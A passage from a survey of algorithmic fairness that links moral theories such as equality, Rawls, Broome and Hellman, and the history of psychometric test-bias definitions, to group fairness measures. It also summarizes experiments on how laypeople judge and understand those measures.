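A strict egalitarian picks policy 1, although both groups would be better off under policy 2. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection. Under maximin, policy 2 is best. A sufficientarian who sets the minimum at $450 accepts policy 1 or 2. A prioritarian who counts group B's gains double picks policy 3, and one who counts them triple picks policy 2. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) evaluates decision policies this way from a regulator's viewpoint, focusing on equality and Rawls. Error rates alone are not enough to choose a policy, because they don't measure what each decision is worth to the people affected.

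Most theories of distributive justice compare individuals, although Rawls illustrated the difference principle with social classes. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) argues from this that group measures test whether departures from a just distribution fall more heavily on some groups than on others, not whether the distribution itself is just. Suppose everyone in a town should get 10 hours of home care, but in each of two groups half the people get 20 hours and half get none. The group averages are equal, yet nobody has the right amount. Group measures therefore have a clear purpose, but a narrower one than their supporters usually claim. Real systems always depart from the ideal somewhere, so an auditor needs to check both whether the distribution is just and whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups.

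Anderson's own view is a form of relational equality. She cares less about equal shares than about whether people can live together as equals, without some dominating or looking down on others. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) applies her view to hiring and concludes that researchers would have to rethink their formal models of fairness entirely. No standard measure expresses relational equality, but relational equality can sometimes be a reason to use one. For example, Binns suggests that equal search rates at airports may help preserve a sense of social solidarity.

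### How a moral judgment selects a measure

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, derive measures from moral judgments instead of pairing them by resemblance. Someone first has to decide what a just outcome would be, which settles two quantities. U is the benefit or harm at stake. J, the justifier, is whatever justifies giving some people more of U than others, such as need, effort or merit. Fair equality of chances requires people with the same J to have the same average U, whatever their group:

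E(U | J = j, A = a) = E(U | J = j, A = b), for every value j

Here E means the average. The principle covers only groups that matter socially, such as races or religions, so it doesn't apply to Hedden's two rooms. Two people with the same J may still get different results through bad luck, as long as the luck doesn't favor one group.

Suppose a fallible grader gives an A or a B to exam papers from 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, and a perfect test later shows which grade each paper deserved.

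| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| A papers that got an A | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |
| B papers that got an A | 1 of 201 | 100 of 102 |
| A grades that were correct | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |
| B grades that were correct | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |

Each grade is correct two-thirds of the time in both groups, so sufficiency holds. To apply the principle, we have to say what justifies a better grade. If it is the quality of the paper, J is the true label Y. The benefit U is the grade itself, Ŷ, which is 1 for an A and 0 for a B. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so the principle becomes

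P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

This criterion is called separation, or equalized odds, and the grader violates it badly. A Buddhist student who writes an A paper has a 2 percent chance of receiving an A, while a Muslim student who writes one has a more than 99 percent chance.

A different judgment leads to a different measure. Suppose a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and recommends racing only to those it considers unlikely to have a fatal crash. On one view of warnings, people who race on the company's recommendation have a strong claim to survive, and people who ignore its advice have a weaker one. The recommendation then justifies unequal outcomes, so J = Ŷ, and the benefit is survival, so U = Y. Substituting these gives

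P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b), for ŷ = 1 and ŷ = 0

which is sufficiency. People with the same recommendation must be equally likely to survive, whatever their group.

Loi and colleagues admit they chose the racing example for convenience. They suggest insurance as a more realistic case, where people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims. They also accept that their principle may rarely support either measure. A loan, for instance, helps borrowers who repay it and can ruin those who don't, so its benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome.

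The derivation is valid and shows where people who prefer different measures disagree, but it can't resolve the disagreement. Someone who thinks the Buddhist students had worse teachers may deny that the quality of a paper justifies the grade, and would have to replace J with something else.

### The moral case for demographic parity

If everyone has an equal claim to a benefit, J is the same for everyone and drops out of the formula. If the benefit is the decision itself, the formula then reduces to demographic parity. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) examines when this measure is morally required. It distinguishes a person's potential at birth, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a decision-maker sees. Groups with equal potential may develop different abilities, or may be measured differently even when their abilities are the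 same. For example, a lender's records may show more missed payments by women because lenders quietly gave men more time to pay, which is measurement bias. The records may also show this because more women are single parents and have trouble repaying, which the researchers call life's bias.

This suggests that acceptance rates should be equal if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or unjust circumstances. Applying this rule requires a theory of which circumstances are unjust. Rawls, for example, accepts some inequalities that come from native talent, while luck egalitarians do not. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even though this gives those children an advantage.

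The researchers then reject the rule because of two counterexamples. In the first, discrimination has forced many mothers in one group to live near chemical factories, where pollution causes a severe disorder in their babies. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a model predicts perfectly who needs it. That group therefore gets the treatment more often. Equalizing the rates would mean withholding it from a baby who needs it or giving it to one who doesn't, which would benefit nobody. So demographic parity would be wrong here, even though the gap comes from injustice.

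In the second example, drones rescue people from a flood. The drones save more lives in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a model that maximizes rescues gives city residents, who mostly belong to one group, ten times the suburban residents' chance of survival. Nobody was forced to live in either place, but the researchers still think fairness favors equal chances, because everyone has the same claim to rescue.

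The first example is convincing but unusual, because the treatment harms anyone who doesn't need it, whereas people turned down for a job usually wanted it. The paper concedes that the second example is less secure, because equal chances would save fewer lives, and it recommends a compromise between equality and the number of people saved.

Equal rates can also hurt the group they are supposed to help. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) cites simulations in which a lender equalized acceptance rates by giving a disadvantaged group many loans its members couldn't afford. In a substantial number of runs, the damage from defaults outweighed the benefit of easier credit.

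### Claims, lotteries and shared algorithms

The philosopher John Broome thinks fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, it can't be divided between them, but a lottery can give them equal chances. If one claim is somewhat stronger, Broome would hold a weighted lottery, because it seems implausible to him that someone should have no chance because their claim is slightly weaker. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are not persuaded and suggest that perhaps the strongest claim should simply win.

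Broome's theory requires more than any group measure does. If a model accepts 80 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, the true positive rates match. But most models give the same application the same answer every time, so each qualified applicant is certain to be either accepted or rejected, rather than having an 80 percent chance. Loi and colleagues therefore doubt that Broome's theory can justify the measures now in use.

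The theory matters more when many firms rely on one algorithm, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. Kyle Behm was rejected from every job he applied for and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule can become a moral problem when it shuts a person out everywhere, even though it is not one in itself.

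Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of algorithms doesn't change how many people go without one. When two firms share a ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second. But if the firms rank candidates separately, someone they both rank second can end up without a job, because each firm hires its own first choice.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that giving more people a chance by using several algorithms need not be fairer, even on Broome's theory. Suppose two candidates' merits entitle them to chances of 90 and 10 percent. A shared algorithm that gives them 100 and 0 percent comes closer to those chances than a mixture of algorithms that gives them 50 percent each. This argument works well for hiring but less well for loans, because lenders don't have a fixed number to give out, and a borrower whom one shared model wrongly rejects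 may find no credit anywhere.

### Objections to accurate predictions

A prediction can be accurate and still make things worse for people whom society has already wronged. Black Americans have less income and wealth on average than white Americans. A bank that uses income and wealth to predict repayment will turn down Black applicants more often, even if its data contain no errors and it never records race. Hellman says that where the gap results from discrimination, the bank compounds the injustice by carrying it into a new area of the victims' lives. She thinks the bank has a moral reason to avoid this, though other reasons can outweigh it.

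Benjamin Eidelson objects to the consequences instead. He argues that when wealth and poverty follow racial lines, the pattern itself causes harm, and banks should care whether their models help maintain it. Unlike Hellman's objection, his does not depend on whether an injustice caused the poverty. It would still apply if a racial gap had a cause that involved no injustice. A white borrower who is poor because of a wrongful conviction, however, has a complaint on Hellman's view even though his poverty is not part of a racial pattern.

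Binns cites a related argument by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. If crime is more common in one group partly because of what the majority does or fails to do, the majority cannot treat the crime rate as a plain fact that justifies profiling. None of these arguments provides a measure, so a bank that accepted both Hellman's and Eidelson's reasons would still have to decide how many bad loans to accept in order to act on them.

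### Complaints that compare no one

Some people object to how a system treats them without comparing themselves with anyone else. The philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that what justice requires for a person sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes doesn't. American constitutional law makes a similar distinction between equal protection and due process. Some scholars would reserve the word "fairness" for claims that involve a comparison with others, but the literature on algorithms covers both kinds.

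The simplest of these complaints is that a prediction is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank where several borrowers named Jamila happened to default, so its model gives a lower score to the next Jamila, who would have repaid. She can object without knowing how the model treated anyone else. But every imperfect system makes mistakes, so she needs a further reason to call this one unfair, such as the lack of any plausible connection between her name and her finances.

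A second complaint is that a model judges people by what others like them have done. If smokers are less productive on average, an employer who rejects a hardworking smoker seems to punish him for other people's behavior. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that a skills test also generalizes, because it judges an applicant by how past workers with similar scores performed on the job. If generalizing were always wrong, almost no method of selection would be acceptable. The smoker has a better complaint if the employer could easily have given him the test.

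People may also object when nobody will explain a decision to them. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know how an institution decides so that they can plan their lives and correct its mistakes. Others think that an explanation is part of treating someone with respect, even if it would change nothing. These reasons call for different explanations. An applicant needs to know which facts counted against her if she wants to correct an error, and what she could change if she wants to plan ahead.

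Finally, some think that certain decisions require a human. Linda Eggert argues that machines cannot appreciate the moral side of what they do. But human judgment has its own faults. Albright found that judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

### Is fairness the right complaint?

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the concern with discrimination has drawn attention away from more important objections. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, he argues, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, which may be unjust to all of them. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods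 in jail. The answers rated jail as so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify jailing them.

A bias audit can miss the main problem with hiring software. Reporters found that Retorio, a video-analysis tool, gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the same video. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and even fair equality of chances, which Loi and colleagues present as only one condition of a fair procedure. Narayanan also thinks tools like Retorio demean applicants by making them perform for a machine.

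In other cases, people mainly need a way to appeal. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after an automated system helped officials accuse people of welfare fraud. Other disputes are political. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the areas based on efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he thinks the public, not scholars, should decide how much of the country's past injustice a company must offset.

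The category error in his title is treating fairness as a property of an algorithm when it belongs to the whole institution that uses it. After Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. Testing the score alone could not have revealed this disparity, which arose mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere. Within counties, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

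Narayanan's examples show that a fair score is not enough, but comparing groups can still be useful. He acknowledges that public pressure over discrimination led Amazon to drop a résumé screener that was biased against women, and British police to change a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods. He also accepts fairness measures as diagnostics that can reveal a problem in the larger system. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp add that these measures are practical to keep because engineers know how to build them into training, but would find it much harder to build in a borrower's long-term finances.

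Narayanan complains that employers use automated interviews mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centers, and rarely to hire the engineers who build the software. This complaint also depends on a comparison, so an audit of a single tool cannot detect the pattern, but a survey of how employers screen applicants for different jobs could.

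## How do psychologists define fairness, and what do people judge fair?

Employers screened applicants with written tests long before they used automated interviews. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money, so people began to ask whether the tests discriminated. Psychologists who debated this question developed most of today's group measures of fairness about forty years before machine learning researchers did. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their answers. Other psychologists have studied when people feel fairly treated, and more recent experiments have tested which algorithms people consider fair.

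### Fair tests

A test works much like a simple model. The questions are its features, and the marks add up to a score that a college or employer uses to predict how well someone will do.

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the test publisher Educational Testing Service, gave the first mathematical definition of test bias in the late 1960s. Her rule uses a single regression line for everyone, the straight line that best predicts a later result from the test score. The test is biased for a group if the line's predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.8 for everyone who scores 60, but Black students with that score go on to average 3.1 and white students 2.7. A college that relied on the line would underestimate its Black applicants, and Cleary thought predictions that were too low might well be called unfair.

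Cleary tested her rule at three state-supported colleges by comparing students' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, with their college grades. She identified students' race from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organization NAACP and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received, so any bias by Cleary's definition favored them. But her rule assumes that the grades are accurate. If professors graded Black students unfairly low, a test that predicted those grades perfectly would still pass. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased and the grades even more biased.

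In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that each group should receive places in proportion to the number of its members who would succeed. If a group would supply 30 percent of the successful students, it should get 30 percent of the places. In the notation of the four cells, this ratio must be the same in every group:

(TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

The ratio in Thorndike's rule divides the number of people accepted from a group by the number who would succeed, whether or not they are the same people. It also equals the true positive rate divided by the positive predictive value, so a group can pass with a low true positive rate if its positive predictive value is low too. The invented hiring model passes because it accepts 50 people from group A, where 50 are qualified, and 20 from group B, where 20 are qualified. Group C also passes, with 50 accepted and 50 qualified, even though its qualified applicants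 have a 60 percent chance of being accepted, compared with 80 percent in group A.

COMPAS fails Thorndike's ratio rule. By ProPublica's counts, it gave 114 higher-risk ratings for every 100 rearrests among Black defendants and 88 for every 100 among white defendants. Hedden's coin predictor violates this rule too, along with nine other criteria.

### Darlington's comparison

In 1971, Richard Darlington restated Cleary's and Thorndike's rules in terms of correlations to make them easier to compare, and added two criteria of his own. A correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. Each of the four criteria sets the correlation that a fair test's score S may have with group membership A. The examples below assume that later success Y has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the test score.

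| Criterion | Correlation allowed between group and score | In the example | Closest measure today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's rule | ρ(A,Y) / ρ(S,Y) | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike's rule | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 | None |
| Group has no effect on the score beyond its link with success | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(S,Y) | 0.1 | Separation |
| Score unrelated to group | 0 | 0 | Independence |

Under Cleary's rule, scores can be twice as strongly related to group as success is. Thorndike objected that a college with one cut-off would then give the lower-scoring group fewer places than its number of successful students would justify. Cleary's rule also allows a less accurate test to have a stronger relation with group. If the test's correlation with success fell to 0.25, the allowed correlation between group and score would rise to 0.8 under Cleary's rule but drop to 0.05 under the third criterion.

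Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group. In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions for risk scores. Thorndike's value always lies between those of the first and third criteria, and Darlington warned that such a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody". The matches in the last column with today's measures are exact only when the quantities have a joint normal distribution, because otherwise two quantities can be uncorrelated but still have a nonlinear relationship.

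Other definitions from these years match today's measures more directly. In 1966 Robert Guion wrote that people with equal chances of success on the job should have equal chances of being hired, a special case of individual fairness. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values without recommending them. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described both equalized odds and full sufficiency in 1976, but rejected them because they thought both would work only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that their argument wrongly claimed that equalized odds also requires equal base rates. The lottery for group B is a counterexample, since it satisfies equalized odds with base rates of 50 and 20 percent.

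These researchers also disagreed about what to judge. Cleary judged the test itself. That made sense for a test publisher, which couldn't know how many places each college would have. Thorndike, Cole and Linn judged how an institution used the test, including where it set the cut-off. Computer scientists later had to make the same distinction between a score and the decision based on it.

### Why the search for a formula stopped

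The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fairness. After that, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of a fair test seems to have stopped.

One reason was that the researchers increasingly saw the choice between definitions as a choice between values. Darlington wanted institutions to state openly how much predicted performance they would give up to admit someone from a disadvantaged group, and then to pick the test that best served that aim. Petersen and Novick argued that parity rules could authorize the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They preferred to maximize expected utility, counting greater equality of opportunity as one of the benefits. Both proposals require someone to decide how much weight to give equality, and specialists in testing have no special authority to make that decision.

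The definitions also didn't answer the public's main objection. In 1969 the new Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests, which it said people used to justify denying economic opportunity. In 1974 the NAACP demanded a moratorium on tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Supporters of testing worried that the alternatives, such as interviews, would be more subjective. In 2001 Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair, and that the profession and the public often held different views of fairness.

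The US Employment Service put one idea into practice in 1981, when it began to rank job seekers within their own ethnic group. A Black applicant who did better than 80 percent of Black applicants counted the same as a white applicant who did better than 80 percent of white applicants. Silva's illustration of demographic parity uses the same method, but ranks people within each sex. The agency introduced its ranking without public debate. The practice was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in 1991.

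Test designers also began checking individual questions for bias. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman called a question unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Specialists call a violation differential item functioning. Suppose that among people who scored 30 out of 50, 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women got a certain question right. The designers would look for a reason, such as a reference to a sport that more men follow, and might drop the question. Designers still use this method, which needs no data on how people do later. But they usually measure ability by the total score on the same test, so they would not detect a bias that put women at the same disadvantage on every question.

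Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no equivalent in machine learning. They suggest comparing features between groups at the same predicted outcome, for example the incomes of men and women with the same predicted chance of repaying a loan.

Professional guidelines for testing no longer rely on a single formula to define fairness. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, treats fairness as part of validity, which is whether scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A gap between groups' average scores is a reason to look for bias, but does not prove it. The guidelines also cover matters that no group measure captures, such as whether a disability prevents someone from showing what they know.

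### When people feel fairly treated

Social psychologists asked what makes people feel fairly treated, whereas Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions of fairness don't depend on what test takers think of the test.

J. Stacy Adams developed equity theory in the 1960s. He proposed that people compare what they get out of a job, relative to what they put in, with the same ratio for someone else:

my outcomes / my inputs = their outcomes / their inputs

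Outcomes include pay and status, and inputs include effort and skill. A worker who earns $900 for 30 hours may feel underpaid next to a colleague who earns $800 for 20 hours, because their ratios of pay to hours worked are $30 and $40 an hour. Adams predicted that the colleague would feel some discomfort too. Each person decides what counts as an input, so two people can disagree about whether the same wages are fair.

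In 1975 Morton Deutsch argued that whether people divide things by equity (reward in proportion to contribution), equality or need depends on what they want to achieve. He expected equity to dominate when the aim is productivity, equality when the aim is good relations within a group, and need when the aim is people's welfare. If he was right, people should judge a hiring model and a model that assigns medical care by different rules.

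Gerald Leventhal argued in 1980 that people also care about how a decision comes about. He listed six rules for a fair procedure:

- **Consistency:** it works the same way for everyone.
- **Bias suppression:** decision-makers set aside their own interests and prejudices.
- **Accuracy:** it relies on good information.
- **Correctability:** people can get mistakes put right.
- **Representativeness:** it takes account of the concerns of the people it affects.
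- **Ethicality:** it respects accepted moral standards.

A risk score such as COMPAS does well on consistency, since it applies one formula to every defendant, but worse on correctability, because the company keeps the weights secret, so defendants cannot check the calculation.

Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added in 1986 that people also judge fairness by how others treat them while carrying out a procedure. Researchers now usually split this into interpersonal justice, which means respect, and informational justice, which means honest and adequate explanation. These are two of the four dimensions of organizational justice, along with distributive justice (outcomes) and procedural justice (the process). An applicant might agree that a better candidate got the job and still resent being rejected automatically without a reason.

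Group fairness measures deal almost entirely with outcomes. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) see some similarity between distributive justice and demographic parity, but they find no formal measure that covers respect, explanation or the right to contest a decision. The similarity is limited because demographic parity reflects equality between groups but ignores contribution and need, which distributive justice also considers.

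*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) applies the wider theory to Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend as little as $25 to borrowers around the world. Kiva's recommendation software helps decide which borrowers a lender sees. The researchers held workshops with nine employees and found that the usual comparison of outcomes left out much of what worried the employees. On a site like this, interactional justice includes whether the people who need loans are represented fairly. The workshops produced a list of indicators for staff to monitor, but borrowers did not take part.

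People's doubts about algorithms often concern the process. *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) cites a survey in which 54 percent of people thought a personal finance score would be effective at finding good customers, but only 32 percent thought it would be fair to the people it scored. It also cites experiments in which people considered personnel algorithms unfair because the software could not judge someone as a whole person.

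### Do people want equal outcomes?

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) tested which group measure best matches people's judgments. The study recruited 100 people for a task about predicting crime and 100 for a task about predicting skin cancer, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each screen showed ten invented people with their race, their sex, what actually happened to them, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants saw up to 20 screens and on each one chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory. A program picked each new screen to narrow down which of four measures best explained a person's choices.

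Demographic parity fitted the choices of 80 percent of participants when they judged predictions of crime, and 73 percent when they judged predictions of cancer. No other measure fitted more than 4 percent. The researchers had expected people to compare error rates in the crime task and accuracy in the cancer task.

Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023), in *Human perceptions of fairness*, found nearly the opposite when they asked 258 people about an algorithm that invites applicants to job interviews. Participants rated demographic parity as less fair than a definition that depends on whether the people invited were eligible. Participants in other experiments also favored measures that take the true outcome into account. In a study of bail by Harrison and colleagues, a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy or demographic parity. Cheng and colleagues found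 support for equalized odds in predictions of child maltreatment.

The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. In hiring, qualified applicants seem to have earned something, so people have a reason to ask who was qualified.

How Srivastava and colleagues presented the information may matter as much. Anyone can spot a violation of demographic parity by looking at the predictions alone, whereas the other measures require matching ten predictions with ten outcomes and then comparing fractions. To check whether people had relied on demographic parity because it was easier to judge, the researchers ran a small version of the study that displayed each measure already calculated. Demographic parity then fitted the answers of 17 of 20 people in the crime task but only 9 of 20 in the cancer task. Ease therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the crime result, though it may explain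 the cancer result. Asking which algorithm is "discriminatory" may also draw more attention to differences in how groups are treated than asking which is fair.

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between three algorithms, which they described by their accuracy:

| | Overall | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Algorithm 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Algorithm 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

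People put more weight on overall accuracy when a mistake could shorten someone's life than when it meant a longer bout of flu. The researchers concluded that accuracy matters more than equality when the stakes are high. But the equal algorithm is worse than the first for both women and men, so participants may only have been rejecting equality that helps nobody, which philosophers criticize as leveling down.

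### Blind and affirmative algorithms

Morse and colleagues tested how job seekers react when a company describes its hiring algorithm. They asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine finding an advertisement for a suitable job. Every version of the advertisement said that algorithms screened the applicants and were designed for inclusive and fair recruiting, and three of the four versions added to this statement.

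| What the notice added | Average rating for procedural fairness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.35 |
| The algorithms do not consider race, gender and other protected traits | 3.57 |
| Black and white applicants get interviews at similar rates | 3.31 |
| Qualified Black and white applicants get interviews at similar rates | 3.39 |

Participants rated fairness through unawareness the fairest of the three, although some of the same researchers had predicted it would look the least fair. It scored modestly higher than the plain notice, by about a third of a standard deviation. When the researchers analyzed men separately from everyone else, they found no effect among the men. Participants were also not reliably more interested in applying to the company.

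The experiment reveals little about demographic parity or equal opportunity. When asked what the algorithms did, people who had read about either definition gave much the same answers as people who had read the plain notice. Only those two notices mentioned Black and white applicants, which may have put some readers off. Participants given the unawareness notice read that blindness ensures equal treatment. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false because of proxies, but they did not tell the participants.

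In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes towards algorithms that deliberately favor some groups, as well as ones that treat groups equally. The 1,193 participants, all US residents, read about an algorithm for hiring or for bail. The "fair" version was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group. The "affirmative" version favored members of historically marginalized groups over similar people, and the "discriminatory" version favored members of privileged groups. The researchers did not use these labels in the descriptions.

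On average, the fair version received better ratings than the other two in both settings, and liberals and conservatives rated it about equally. For hiring, liberals rated the affirmative version about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. For bail, ratings of the affirmative version split more clearly by race than by politics, with white participants less favorable than others. These divisions were small compared with the differences between the algorithms. In fairness ratings for hiring, for example, the type of algorithm accounted for about ten times as much variation as its interaction with politics.

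People disagreed partly because they had different groups in mind. When asked who was marginalized, 82 percent named racial minorities, 23 percent named women or men, 16 percent named people on low incomes and 13 percent named LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were generally more likely to name such groups. Some participants first read two paragraphs on the history of discrimination, but this had no significant effect on their ratings.

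The broad support for the fair algorithm doesn't help to choose between group measures. Its description compared people with similar qualifications or criminal records, and almost everyone agrees that such people should be treated the same. The measures conflict when qualifications or records differ between groups, and participants didn't have to say what should happen in that case.

### Merit and the reasons for a gap

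*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2020) asked participants how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. They rated three options: give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or split it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70 and 40 percent, a proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. The researchers call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", but it is unrelated to calibrated scores. It is much closer to Adams's equity theory, because both applicants get the same amount per percentage point of their repayment rate.

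The 200 participants in the first study saw no information about race or gender. They generally considered the proportional split the fairest. They rated it above an equal split except when the rates were nearly the same, at 55 and 50 percent. They also rated it above giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55 and 50 or 70 and 40 percent, but the preference was not clear when the gap was wider.

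Two further studies, each with 1,800 people, also told participants the applicants' race or gender. When the applicants' rates were 90 and 10 percent or 100 and 20 percent, participants considered it fairer to give all the money to the better applicant than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was Black or, in the other study, a woman. When the better applicant was a white man, they rated the two options about the same. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for affirmative action. The support is limited, because participants were more willing to reward a disadvantaged applicant who already had the better record, and most affirmative action also helps people with weaker records.

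People may also have liked the proportional split because it was a compromise between two extremes. Many decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, offer no such middle option.

People's views of a gap between groups also depend on what they think caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked participants about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on race A is 88 percent accurate, and a model trained only on race B is 78 percent accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems on a scale from 1 to 7: one that is 88 percent accurate for both races, one that is 83 percent accurate for both, and one that keeps the gap, with 88 percent for race A and 78 percent for race B.

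When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants rated the system that kept the gap highest on average. They clearly preferred it to the system that averaged the two accuracies, but it was less certain that they preferred it to the one that raised both races to the higher accuracy. Their preference also depended on how much training data each race had. If the race with more data had the more accurate model, participants no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap, presumably because the extra data could explain it. If the race with more data had the less accurate model, they were more willing to accept the gap, as though cancer were harder to detect in that group.

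Oddly, people did not clearly favor the system that was 88 percent accurate for everyone, which would help race B without hurting race A. They may have doubted that such a system was possible, or treated the separate models' figures as normal. The researchers present the study as a test of infra-marginality, but the evidence is indirect because they showed participants accuracy figures instead of base rates or the spread of risk. The sample was also unusual. Of the 380 people who began the survey, most were recruited from university mailing lists and data science groups, and only 85 finished it and passed the checks for attention and consistency.

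### Do people understand the measures?

People's preference for a fairness measure means little if they misunderstand it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) explained a fairness measure to people as a rule for a hiring manager, then tested whether they understood it. One question was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

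In a first survey, 147 people scored an average of 6.2 out of 9 on questions about demographic parity. In a second survey, 349 people each answered questions about one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or equal opportunity stated in terms of either false negatives or false positives. After the researchers removed questions that did not work well, the average score was 53 percent. This is not far above guessing, because most of the original questions had only two possible answers. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school.

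Participants found the false negative version of equal opportunity the hardest, scoring 11 points lower on it than on demographic parity. It concerns qualified applicants who do not get an offer, and several participants could not see why a manager would reject them. Only four questions about this version passed the researchers' checks, so its exact score is uncertain.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it slightly less. Saha and colleagues worry that those who understand least may therefore be the least likely to protest. But the correlation in the second survey was weak, at 0.11.

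Guidance can change which measure people choose. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) asked 109 science and engineering students in Zurich to judge an employment agency that uses predictions to assign job coaching. The model was right about 77 percent of white job seekers and 72 percent of Black ones. Of all white job seekers, 69 percent got coaching and then found a job, compared with 46 percent of Black job seekers.

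Half of the students chose directly among four measures. The others first decided who benefits from coaching and whether people who will not find work deserve it equally, and their answers determined the measure. Without guidance, 19 of 54 students chose to compare accuracy and 17 chose equal opportunity. With guidance, 6 of 55 arrived at comparing accuracy and 31 at equal opportunity. This difference may not reflect a large change in views, because half of the possible combinations of answers led to equal opportunity, so students who answered at random would have reached it about half the time.

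Each student then worked out the gap on their own measure and rated the same agency decisions on a seven-point scale. Those who compared accuracy, where the gap was 5 points, gave an average rating of 4.2. Those who compared the shares of people who got coaching and then a job, where the gap was 23 points, gave an average of 2.5. An agency could therefore make its system look much fairer by choosing which measure to publish.

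### What a majority can settle

These experiments don't together support one definition of fairness, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Saxena and colleagues asked how to divide money between two people, Morse and colleagues asked about a company's promise, and Srivastava and colleagues asked people to compare predictions for groups. Someone could consistently want a proportional split of a loan, an employer that ignores race, and equal rates of crime predictions.

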